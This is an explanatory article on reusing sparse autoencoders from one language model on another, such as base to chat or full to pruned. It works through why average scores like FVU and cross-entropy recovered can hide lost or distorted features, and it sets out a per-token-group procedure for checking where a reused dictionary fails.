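# Detecting features lost or distorted when a sparse autoencoder is reused on another model

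## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how is one reused?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs, because many of the learned directions match something a person can name, such as text in Chinese. An SAE learns from the internal states of one model, called the source model. Because training a new SAE takes a lot of compute, people often reuse it on another model, called the target model, which is usually a fine-tuned, compressed or later version of the source. The SAE can miss or distort some of what the target model represents even when its average quality scores stay close to those on the source.

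### Activations, encoder and decoder

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. This running sum is called the residual stream. The vector for one token after one layer is an activation, $x \in \mathbb{R}^n$. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and $n = 1{,}152$. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) normally works on the activations from a single layer.

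Activations are hard to read coordinate by coordinate, since one coordinate tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: the model represents more features than it has coordinates, and so stores them as overlapping directions. A feature, in this sense, is something the model itself represents. An SAE tries to recover features by learning $M$ directions, with $M$ much larger than $n$. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write its two halves as

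$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder computes one pre-activation for each of $M$ encoder directions (the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$) by taking the dot product of the activation with that direction and adding a bias. The activation function $\sigma$ then sets most of the pre-activations to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining nonzero value $f_i$ by a decoder direction $d_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adds up the products. Each encoder direction and its matching decoder direction belong to one unit, called a latent, which fires on a token when $f_i(x) > 0$. The encoder and all the directions together make up the dictionary. The residual error, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activation that the reconstruction leaves out.

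McDougall and colleagues call the learned unit a "latent" to distinguish it from the feature it may or may not capture. The distinction matters in practice when a sparse autoencoder is reused, because its latents stay the same while the target model's features may have changed.

Training minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

where $S$ penalises dense activity and $\lambda$ sets the price. Nothing in this loss refers to meaning. Labels come later: a language model reads passages on which a latent fires, proposes a description, and then has to pick out, from the description alone, which of a fresh set of passages make the latent fire. A label is therefore a summary of how the latent behaved on the source model.

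### How the activation function decides which latents fire

Three activation functions account for most SAEs in use. The oldest, ReLU, keeps every positive pre-activation and sets the rest to zero. It needs a penalty to become sparse, normally the sum of the latent values (the L1 penalty), and that penalty has a side effect. Take a single latent with a decoder direction of length one, and let $a$ be the coefficient that would reconstruct the activation best. Minimising $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the latent comes out too small whenever it fires. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, avoid this shrinkage with JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$:

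$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta_i}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Values above the threshold pass through untouched, and the penalty counts active latents and ignores their size. (A hard step provides no gradient for learning the threshold, so training substitutes an approximate gradient for pre-activations close to it.)

TopK instead ranks the pre-activations on each token, keeps the $k$ largest and zeroes the others. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) needed no sparsity penalty with TopK, because $k$ directly sets the number of active latents.

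For example, suppose five latents have pre-activations of 4.0, 1.5, 0.6, 0.2 and −1.0 on some token in the source model. When the autoencoder is reused on the target model, the first drops to 0.5 and the others stay the same. Let $k$ be 2 and let every JumpReLU threshold be 1.0.

| Activation function | Latents firing on the source | Latents firing on the target |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
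| TopK | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| JumpReLU | 1, 2 | 2 |

JumpReLU loses a latent and the count falls. TopK promotes latent 3, whose own pre-activation never moved, and the count stays at two. So the number of active latents can serve as a warning sign for a JumpReLU dictionary, but for a TopK dictionary it is close to useless. (Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU after the ranking, so the count could in principle dip below $k$, but they found the $k$ largest values almost always positive.)

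### The standard scores

*Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).* This is the squared residual error divided by the error of a trivial reconstruction that always returns the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

If the squared residual error averages 30 and the squared distance from the mean averages 200, FVU is 0.15. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a value above 1 means the SAE reconstructs activations less accurately than predicting the mean every time would. For a reused dictionary, both averages come from the target model's activations.

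*Explained variance.* Many people treat this as one minus FVU, which would be 0.85 in the example. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a slightly different formula, with a sum over the coordinates $j$ of the activation:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \text{Var}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \text{Var}(x_j)}.$$

The variance formula excludes any error that is constant across tokens, while FVU includes it. If 10 of the 30 units of squared error come from a constant offset, the variance formula includes only the other 20 and returns 0.90. The gap between the two measures is probably small on the source model, because training adjusts the decoder bias to remove any constant offset. It may be larger on a target model whose average activation has shifted, so a comparison between two papers should start with which formula each one used.

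*L0* is the average number of latents active per token, $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$. Three tokens with 40, 60 and 80 active latents give an L0 of 60.

*Cross-entropy recovered.* The scores above look only at the activation. This one measures what the reconstruction does to the model's predictions. A language model's cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. To compute the score, one replaces the activation with its reconstruction, lets the remaining layers run, and records the new loss $H^*$. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, place this loss between two others, the loss of the untouched model $H_{\text{orig}}$ and the loss $H_0$ after replacing the activation with zeros:

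$$\text{recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

With $H_{\text{orig}} = 2.0$, $H_0 = 12.0$ and $H^* = 2.5$, the score is $9.5/10$, or 95%.

That score makes the SAE look better than it is. A rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.5 means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token has fallen from about 13.5% to 8.2%. The score is high because its baseline is the model with the residual stream zeroed, which performs so badly that almost anything looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on GPT-4, yet the loss with the SAE in place matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. McDougall and colleagues instead report the increase in loss (0.5 in the example), which is easier to interpret.

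All of these are averages over tokens, so they depend on which tokens are included. McDougall and colleagues average over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding the special tokens for padding and for the start and end of a sequence.

### Base models, chat models and the chat template

A base model has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and it will continue whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into a chat model by fine-tuning, that is, by training it further on a smaller and more deliberate dataset. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, describes the usual first stage. The data are pairs of a prompt $x_i$ and a desired response $y_i$, and training minimises

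$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Reinforcement learning often follows. Chat models also go by the names "instruct" and "instruction-tuned".

A chat model receives the whole conversation as a single run of tokens, and the chat template uses control tokens and fixed text to mark where each turn begins and whose turn it is. In the Gemma template, the question "What is the capital of France?" becomes a token for the start of the text, a token that opens a turn, the word "user", a line break, the question, a token that closes the turn, a line break, the turn-opening token again, the word "model", and a last line break. The model's reply comes next. The nine items around the question are the chat-template tokens. Ordinary pretraining text seldom contains such sequences, so an SAE trained on that text has little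 chance to learn directions for them.

### Why people reuse SAEs, and in what ways

People reuse SAEs mostly because training them takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on activations from 40 billion tokens, and that SAE covered one layer of one model. A useful release needs many more SAEs. Gemma Scope 2, the suite that McDougall and colleagues describe, appeared in December 2025 according to Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a page on a website that hosts SAEs and their labels. The suite covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with JumpReLU SAEs at three places in each layer. The basic set has two widths (roughly 16,000 and 256,000 latents) and two sparsity levels, which makes 312 SAEs for the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B alone. For the chat models, the team fine-tuned the base-model SAEs instead of training new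 ones from scratch, citing earlier DeepMind results that most latents survive the transfer.

Other suites leave more models without their own SAEs. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides TopK SAEs, with $k$ set to 50 or 100, for seven models from Alibaba's Qwen family, six of which are base models. Anyone studying the chat version of one of those six has to either train an SAE from scratch on the chat model (a native dictionary) or apply the base model's SAE with its weights unchanged (a reused dictionary).

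Reuse takes four main forms:

- From base to chat, an SAE trained on the base model decomposes the activations of the chat model built from it.
- Between checkpoints, one SAE follows a model through training, as when Chopra applied frozen Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to Gemma 3 1B after every 400 fine-tuning examples.
- From a full model to a pruned one, the SAE stays fixed while someone sets a share of the model's weights to zero to make it cheaper to run, the case that Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, examine.
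- Between different models, a fitted linear map translates the activations of one into the space of the other.

The falling count in the table above occurs in practice when a model is pruned. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that removing half of Gemma 3 1B's weights, smallest first, lowered the L0 of an official Gemma Scope SAE from 11.4 to 4.5.

The fourth form needs a little more explanation, because the two models may have activations of different lengths. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fit two maps between a small model A and a larger model B from the same family. One goes down, $x_B \mapsto P_{\downarrow}x_B + b_{\downarrow}$, and one goes up, $x_A \mapsto P_{\uparrow}x_A + b_{\uparrow}$. An activation from B goes down into A's space, through A's SAE, and back up. Since each map is only a matrix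 and an offset, the whole route collapses into a new SAE on B:

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}P_{\downarrow}, \quad b'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}b_{\downarrow} + b_{\text{enc}}, \quad W'_{\text{dec}} = P_{\uparrow}W_{\text{dec}}, \quad b'_{\text{dec}} = P_{\uparrow}b_{\text{dec}} + b_{\uparrow}.$$

These matrices have rank at most $n_A$, the length of A's activations, so the new SAE can detect and write only within an $n_A$-dimensional part of B's larger space. It cannot reconstruct variation in the remaining dimensions, however good the fit. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a related method in which four models share one SAE through learned adapters, and a fifth is added later without retraining the SAE.

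### Lost, distorted and silent

In each of these cases, researchers reuse the labels along with the weights. Chopra, for example, used the existing Neuronpedia descriptions of latents to sort the changes from fine-tuning into categories such as safety and code. He argues that because the SAE is frozen, any change in its output reflects a real change in the model. That seems right, but the old description may no longer fit the latent.

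A *lost* feature is one that the target model represents but the reused dictionary does not capture, so its information ends up in the residual error. The latent that used to capture it may have stopped firing, or fine-tuning may have created a feature for which the dictionary never had a direction. If the target model no longer represents a feature, its latent should stop firing, and the feature does not count as lost.

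A *distorted* feature still has a latent that fires, but a reader who trusts its label will draw a wrong conclusion. The latent may now fire on different inputs or with the wrong strength. Gupte and colleagues add an easily overlooked case, in which the latent fires on the right inputs but removing it no longer has the same effect on the model's behaviour.

A failure of either kind is *silent* when FVU, L0 and cross-entropy recovered all stay near their source-model values. The SAE still returns a list of active latents with their usual labels, and nothing in the list shows whether those labels are still correct.

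## How can a feature be lost while average scores stay good?

FVU, L0 and cross-entropy recovered are averages over tokens, so the reconstruction can lose a feature that appears on few tokens while these scores barely change.

### How far one lost feature moves the average

Suppose fine-tuning leaves most activations alone but adds a new vector $u$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens. Let $V = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2$ be the variance of the activations, and let $\lVert u \rVert^2 = aV$, so that $a$ is the squared size of the addition relative to the variance. Suppose also that the dictionary cannot reach $u$, meaning that no latent firing on those tokens writes anything along it. (The decoder directions of a large dictionary usually span the whole space, so some combination of them would add up to $u$. The encoder just never selects it.) The reconstruction then stays as it was, and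 the squared residual error on an affected token goes from $\lVert e \rVert^2$ to

$$\lVert e + u \rVert^2 = \lVert e \rVert^2 + 2\,e \cdot u + aV.$$

If the old error $e$ has no tendency to point along $u$, the middle term averages out to zero. Over all tokens the squared error rises by $paV$, and dividing by $V$ gives

$$\Delta\text{FVU} \approx pa.$$

(The new vector also adds slightly to the variance in the denominator, so the exact rise is closer to $pa(1 - \text{FVU})$.)

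If $p = 0.2\%$, $a = 10\%$ and the starting FVU is 15%, the average FVU rises by 0.02 percentage points, to 15.02%. On the affected tokens, FVU rises from 15% to 25%, with the error still divided by the overall variance.

A shift of 0.02 points is also smaller than the noise in a typical test. Suppose the test uses 100,000 tokens, of which 200 carry the new vector, and the error varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 10 points. The overall average then has a standard error of about 0.03 points, which is larger than the shift. The average over the 200 affected tokens has a standard error of 0.7 points, but their shift is 10 points. The loss is therefore easy to detect if the tester knows which tokens to look at.

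Fairly mild changes to a model move the average much further than this. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* reports results for Wanda, a pruning method that multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products. Removing 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights this way raised the official SAE's FVU from 1.1% to 1.6%, an increase 25 times as large as the shift in the example.

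### Some directions count for much more than others

FVU averages over directions as well as tokens, and each direction counts in proportion to its variance. In many language models a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, and these "massive activations" put most of the variance along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split FVU accordingly. With $w_1$ as PC1's share of the variance,

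$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is about 99.9%. The SAEs trained there explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

Those SAEs were native, but the same weighting applies to a reused dictionary, and the two kinds of dilution multiply. For example, a new feature whose squared size is 10% of the variance outside PC1 has an $a$ of only 0.01% relative to the total variance. If the feature appears on 0.2% of tokens, missing it raises average FVU by 0.00002 percentage points, and FVU on the affected tokens by only 0.01 points. Sorting the error by token would also miss this feature unless the tester first removes PC1 from both the error and the activations.

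This matters more for some releases than others. Delisle and Tan found that FVU outside PC1 was typically 2.1 times the total FVU for Gemma Scope 2 and almost 99 times for Qwen-Scope. But the Qwen-Scope ratio fell to nearly 1 when they excluded the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme norms.

### Four ways for a fixed SAE to fail

The calculation above assumes that no latent responds to the change. Three other things can happen, and they affect the scores differently. In a small example, the change in the activation has length 4, so its squared length is 16. Each latent has its own unit-length direction, used for both encoding and decoding, with no bias, a pre-activation of zero before the change, and a JumpReLU threshold of 1.0. Each pre-activation after the change is then 4 times the cosine between the latent's direction and the change.

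- **No latent responds.** The change has a cosine of at most 0.2 with every direction in the dictionary. No pre-activation gets above 0.8, and the whole change ends up in the residual error.
- **The right latent stays under its threshold.** A latent points exactly along the feature and fired at 4.0 on the source model. The target model represents the feature more weakly, at 0.9, so the latent is silent.
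- **The feature spreads over many latents.** The change has a cosine of 0.5 with each of four latents at right angles to one another. Each fires at 2.0, and together they reproduce the change exactly.
- **An unrelated latent fires.** The change has a cosine of 0.5 with a single latent that stands for something else. It fires at 2.0 and happens to cancel a quarter of the squared error.

| Failure | Latents that fire | Squared error left |
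|---|---|---|
| No latent responds | none | 16 |
| Right latent under threshold | none | 0.81 |
| Feature spread over many latents | four | 0 |
| Unrelated latent fires | one, with a wrong label | 12 |

Squared error doesn't reliably show which of these cases would mislead a reader most. The feature spread across several latents gets a perfect score even though no single latent represents it. When an unrelated latent fires, the score is better than when none fires, but the reader gets a false label.

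Pruning provides some evidence for the threshold failure. Removing half of Gemma 3 1B's weights by magnitude cut the number of active latents by more than half and raised FVU from 1.1% to 7.7%. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* suggests that many features had become inactive, but we can't tell from the count alone whether the pruned model still represented them. On Gemma 2 2B, the number of active latents (L0) instead rose from 52.9 to 57.9 when the share of weights removed increased from 30% to 50%, while FVU rose from 37% to 53%. This would happen if unrelated latents started to fire, but the averages aren't enough to confirm that they did.

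Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the spread-out feature more directly in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. They retrained Pythia-160M, a small open model, five times in a row, each time on text generated by its previous version. They trained a control model on the same amount of real text. At each step they applied both the original SAE and a copy fine-tuned on the new activations, then trained classifiers to recognise concepts from the latents. Classifiers limited to the one, two or five most useful latents fell further behind the control with each generation. Fine-tuning the SAE did not fix this, although it restored most of the explained variance. Classifiers with access to every latent stayed close to the control.

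So the information was still in the SAE's output but less concentrated in single latents. This can happen because different sets of latents can give equally good reconstructions. The effect may not be general, since Gemma-2-2B showed no lasting loss of this kind after SAE fine-tuning and each sequence of models was trained only once.

### What the averages showed on real chat models

In 2024, researchers trained SAEs on the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B, then tested each SAE on the other version of the same model. They trained every SAE on the residual stream at a middle layer, and used the Pile, a large public collection of text, for both training and testing. The test scores below exclude tokens with unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total.

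| Target model | SAE | L0 | Cross-entropy recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | native | 101 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | reused | 126 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | native | 27 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | reused | 18 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | native | 60 | 99.40% | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | reused | 219 | 25.32% | −1,499% |

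On Mistral, the two SAEs had similar cross-entropy recovered, but the reused one left 39.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 30.8% for the other, and used 25 more latents per token.

The loss values show why the first measure barely moved. The untouched chat model had a loss of 1.70, and zeroing the activation raised it to 10.37. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and $\ln 32{,}000 = 10.37$, so the zeroed model did no better than giving every token the same probability. That puts 8.67 between the two ends of the scale. With the reused SAE in place the loss was 1.80:

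$$\frac{10.37 - 1.80}{10.37 - 1.70} = \frac{8.57}{8.67} = 98.85\%.$$

With the native SAE it was 1.78. That difference of 0.02 is worth about 0.2 points on the scale.

This score is diluted too. If a lost feature raised the loss by 2.0 on 0.2% of tokens, the average loss would rise by 0.004 and the score would fall by 0.05 points. Later tokens draw on earlier ones, so the loss could also rise on other tokens. On the Pile, $p$ may be close to zero for the features that fine-tuning added, because a chat model rarely uses them on ordinary text. The evaluation also included about 50 instructions with replies generated by Mistral. On the replies, the reused SAE explained 49.7% of the variance and the native one 54.4%.

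For Qwen, the reused SAE explained 17 points less variance than the native one but still scored higher on cross-entropy recovered. Losing features may have raised the score by removing part of what fine-tuning had added. The chat model predicts Pile text worse than its base model does (a loss of 2.99 against 2.29), so a reconstruction that pushes it back towards the base model could improve its predictions. The results on user prompts fit this explanation, since the reused SAE lowered the chat model's loss from 4.20 to 3.69, a score of 104%.

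Reusing the SAE failed outright on Gemma v1 2B. The FVU was about 16, far worse than always predicting the mean, and the loss rose from 3.13 to 10.12. The researchers found that this model's base and chat weights differ unusually much for a fine-tuned model. That is a plausible cause, though the evidence is a single failing pair. It also suggests comparing the two sets of weights before reusing an SAE, which takes little compute. A failure this large is at least easy to notice, because it shows up in every average score.

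### How much people have concluded from one average

If inserting an SAE raises the loss by similar amounts on two models, that is weak evidence that the same features survive in both. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted to remove hazardous biology knowledge from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B but had SAEs only for the base model. Over 409,000 tokens of web text, inserting an SAE raised the loss by 0.8631 on the base model and 0.8860 on the chat model, a difference of less than 3%, and they concluded that the SAE transfers. However, each increase means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell by more than half.

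A later experiment in the same paper is more convincing because it tests the particular latents that Farrell and colleagues relied on, which the average score did not. They suppressed ten biology-related latents in the chat model, then repeated the test with random decoder directions in place of the real ones. The random directions removed much less of the biology knowledge and raised the loss more.

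Average scores from one layer do not always hold at another, either. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compares base and native SAEs on the instruction-tuned version of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The two SAEs gave nearly identical results at every tested layer except the deepest. On Gemma-2-2B, Gupte and colleagues found that the frozen SAE worked well at layer 5, less well at layer 12 and badly at layer 19. The Mistral and Qwen results come only from middle layers, so they may overstate how well reuse works at later layers.

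### High explained variance when the true features are known

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check an SAE against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) therefore uses artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. The features switch on independently, about 20 at a time, and each activation is their weighted sum. Some features appear in roughly 6% of samples and others in 3 in a million, to imitate the long tail in real models. The SAEs were set up to match the data, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

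All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while JumpReLU and two other recent designs recovered only 7–9%. Recovery was judged by how closely the nearest decoder direction matched each feature. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

Differences in firing rates explain much of this. A feature contributes variance roughly in proportion to how often it appears. In this test, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of the variance, while the rarer half account for about 0.7%. An SAE could therefore miss all 1,600 features in the rarer half and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance.

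Rarity doesn't fully explain why features are lost. In a second version of the test, every feature was equally common. A BatchTopK SAE, which selects the largest pre-activations across a whole batch of tokens, still closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features while explaining about 67% of the variance. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A high score is therefore not enough to establish that an SAE has recovered the features.

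Features in real models are not independent, which limits the test, and it used native SAEs, so it doesn't directly measure the effects of reuse. It is still relevant because a feature missing from the target model's reconstruction may never have been in the dictionary, so a comparison with the source model is necessary.

Training a native dictionary may not bring a rare feature back, as a simplified model from Gupte and colleagues helps to show. They consider a linear autoencoder, which keeps the $k$ directions with the most variance and discards the rest. Let $P_0$ be the projection onto the directions learned on the source model, $P_t$ the projection onto the best $k$ directions for the target, and $\Sigma_t$ the covariance of the target's activations. The extra squared error from keeping the old directions is

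$$S = \text{tr}\big[(P_t - P_0)\,\Sigma_t\big] \geq 0.$$

Now add the rare vector $u$ from the dilution example, along a direction that previously had no variance. It brings a variance of about $paV$. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the weakest direction that the autoencoder kept, the formula becomes

$$S = \max(0,\; paV - \lambda_k).$$

Until $paV$ exceeds $\lambda_k$, the retrained autoencoder also leaves out $u$, so the native and reused scores are the same. This simplified case overstates the problem, because a real SAE has many more latents than dimensions and can give one to a rare feature. Still, a native and a reused dictionary could score the same because both miss the same feature.

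Results on real activations also suggest caution about explained variance. Korznikov and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while keeping each decoder direction close to its random starting point (a cosine of at least 0.8). These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for ordinary training. This 6-point gap is smaller than the 8-point gap between the reused and native SAEs on Mistral, although the models and SAEs differ too much for a strict comparison. Ordinary training explained more variance in every comparison they ran, so explained variance does give some information about the directions.

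An SAE with lower reconstruction error can even perform worse on a practical task. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than SAEs for base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-generated text. The difference in error may come partly from the models, since some activations are easier to reconstruct than others.

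### What a good average rules out

A good average at a given layer rules out a general mismatch like the one on Gemma v1 2B, at least for text like the test text. It also supports uses that depend only on the overall reconstruction. What it implies about a single feature follows from turning the dilution formula around. If average FVU is higher by $\Delta$ and the error on other tokens has not fallen, an unreconstructed feature on a fraction $p$ of tokens can have a relative squared size of at most

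$$a \leq \frac{\Delta}{p}.$$

For Mistral, $\Delta$ is 8.3 points. For a feature on 0.2% of tokens, the limit is about 41 times the total variance, which is too high to exclude any feature of interest. To exclude a feature with $a = 10\%$, the two averages would have to agree to within 0.02 points, and neither successful transfer in the 2024 experiment was close to that. Even then, the limit would apply only to features that leave an error, so it would miss a feature spread over several latents. Checking whether a reused dictionary captures a rare behaviour requires measuring the error on the tokens where that behaviour occurs.

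## On which tokens does the reused dictionary fail?

A reused SAE may reconstruct some kinds of token in a chat conversation far worse than others. Computing the error separately for each kind is a quick first check because it needs no training. In published tests, some of the worst errors were on the first token of a text and on certain line breaks, tokens that researchers often remove before computing an average.

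### Procedure

1. Run the SAE on the source model with ordinary text and confirm that it reaches its published scores.
2. Collect conversations in the target model's own chat template, with replies that the target model wrote. Add some ordinary text similar to the SAE's training data.
3. Assign each token to one group: the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, the rest of the first ten positions, line breaks, template tokens before the user's message, template tokens after it, the message itself, and the reply. Some tokens fit two groups, such as a line break inside the template, so decide in advance which group takes priority.
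4. Save the squared residual error and the norm (length) of the activation for every token, without discarding any.
5. For each group, compute the mean and median error and its share of the total squared error.
6. Repeat on the same tokens with the source model and, if one exists, with a native dictionary on the target model.
7. Replace activations with their reconstructions in one group at a time, and measure how much the target model's predictions of the reply change.

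The check on the source model is needed because the wrong activations can still produce a plausible score. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies a Qwen-Scope SAE for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B to the chat version. An initial test gave an explained variance of 0.82 but used activations from four layers before the correct one. At the correct layer, explained variance averaged only 0.50 over 549 prompts that led to a refusal or a wrong answer.

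The source model also provides the baseline for each group, since some tokens are harder to reconstruct even in the unchanged model. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) measured the error by position in the text. For residual-stream SAEs, it started close to zero, rose quickly over the first few tokens and then kept rising more slowly. Replies may therefore have a higher error simply because they come after prompts. The same SAEs also raised the model's loss least on mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), adding typos to the text raised the error of an SAE on GPT-2.

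### What to divide the error by

Let $g$ be a group that contains a fraction $p_g$ of the tokens, let $\mathbb{E}_g$ be the average over that group, and let $V$ be the variance over all tokens. One option is to divide every group's error by the same $V$:

$$\text{FVU}_g^{\text{global}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_g\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{V}, \qquad \text{FVU} = \sum_g p_g\,\text{FVU}_g^{\text{global}}.$$

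This shows how much each group contributes to the overall score. The other option is to divide by the variance within the group, where $\bar{x}_g$ is the group's own mean:

$$\text{FVU}_g^{\text{group}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_g\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_g\,\lVert x - \bar{x}_g \rVert^2}.$$

The two denominators can give very different FVUs. For example, the squared error on the last template token before the reply might average 30 when $V$ is 100. The activations at that token may vary little between prompts, with a variance of only 20 around their own mean. FVU is then 30% with the global denominator and 150% with the group denominator.

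The group denominator is more relevant to questions such as whether the model is about to refuse, because the answer has to lie in how the activation at that position differs between prompts. But it can also exaggerate the damage, because FVU includes constant error, meaning error that is the same for every prompt. If 26 of the 30 units of error are constant, only 4 units vary, which is 20% of the group's variance, so the SAE would have kept most of what distinguishes one prompt from another. The constant part would also cancel out of the refusal direction, which is a difference between two means. The constant and varying parts are therefore worth reporting separately for each template position, because pooling positions adds the differences between them to the variance.

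The group denominator doesn't work for tokens before the user's message. In a model that reads from left to right, an activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it. The BOS token and the fixed template tokens after it therefore have the same activations in every conversation, up to numerical noise. Their variance is zero, so the error has to be divided by something else, such as the squared norm of the activation. Sampling more conversations also adds no information about these tokens.

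### How a few tokens decide the average

The massive activations that put most of the variance along one direction appear on very few tokens. They occur mostly on the first token and on delimiters, according to earlier work reviewed in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026). *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes them as outliers that often exceed the typical scale by several orders of magnitude.

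Because FVU uses squared distances, such tokens can largely determine the score. Suppose 99.8% of tokens have an average squared distance from the mean of 100 and a squared error of 15. If the other 0.2% lie 100 times as far from the mean, their squared distance is 1,000,000 and they account for 95% of the total variance.

| Error on the outliers | Overall FVU | FVU on the other tokens alone |
|---|---|---|
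| 0.1% of their squared distance | 0.8% | 15% |
| 100% of their squared distance | 96% | 15% |

Neither overall figure describes the ordinary tokens, which is why the procedure asks for medians and group shares as well as means.

Excluding the first token is not always enough. Delisle and Tan found that it cut the largest component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left the share at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Anyone working with Qwen-2.5-7B therefore has to find the other outliers by their norm or remove the largest component.

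### Outlier tokens in reused dictionaries

The 2024 experiment on Mistral, Qwen and Gemma gives the clearest evidence of which tokens the dictionary fails on. The researchers took 100,000 tokens from the Pile and listed those whose activation norms exceeded the threshold for exclusion from the headline scores.

| Model | Share of tokens above the threshold | Which tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 0.049% | all BOS |
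| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | 0.169% | 29% BOS, 71% within the first ten positions |
| Gemma v1 2B | 0.189% | all BOS |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | 0.189% | all BOS |
| Mistral-7B | 0.187% | 63% BOS, 26% first line break, 11% paragraph symbols |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.219% | 53% BOS, 46% line breaks |

The thresholds varied by family, from about 1.6 times the average norm for Qwen to 6.6 times for Gemma, so the shares can be compared only within a pair.

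Within the pairs, fine-tuning seems to have created new outliers. In the Qwen chat model, outliers make up 0.169% of tokens, and 29% of them are BOS tokens. These BOS tokens are 0.049% of all tokens, the same share as in the base model, and the remaining 0.12% are new. In Mistral, the BOS share hardly changed, but outlier line breaks rose from about 0.05% of tokens to 0.10%. An exclusion list made from the source model would miss many of these new outliers.

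The base and chat SAEs each reconstructed the other model's outlier tokens very badly. These were under 0.25% of tokens, but they inflated the average error and L0 and caused cascading errors when the researchers inserted the SAE into the model. The errors probably cascade because tokens with massive activations often act as attention sinks, which later tokens give a large share of their attention. A bad reconstruction of the first token can then disturb predictions throughout the text.

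Fine-tuning the Mistral base SAE on only 5 million tokens of chat-model activations repaired this failure. Even with no tokens excluded, the fine-tuned SAE matched the quality of a native SAE trained on 800 million tokens.

### What filtering removes

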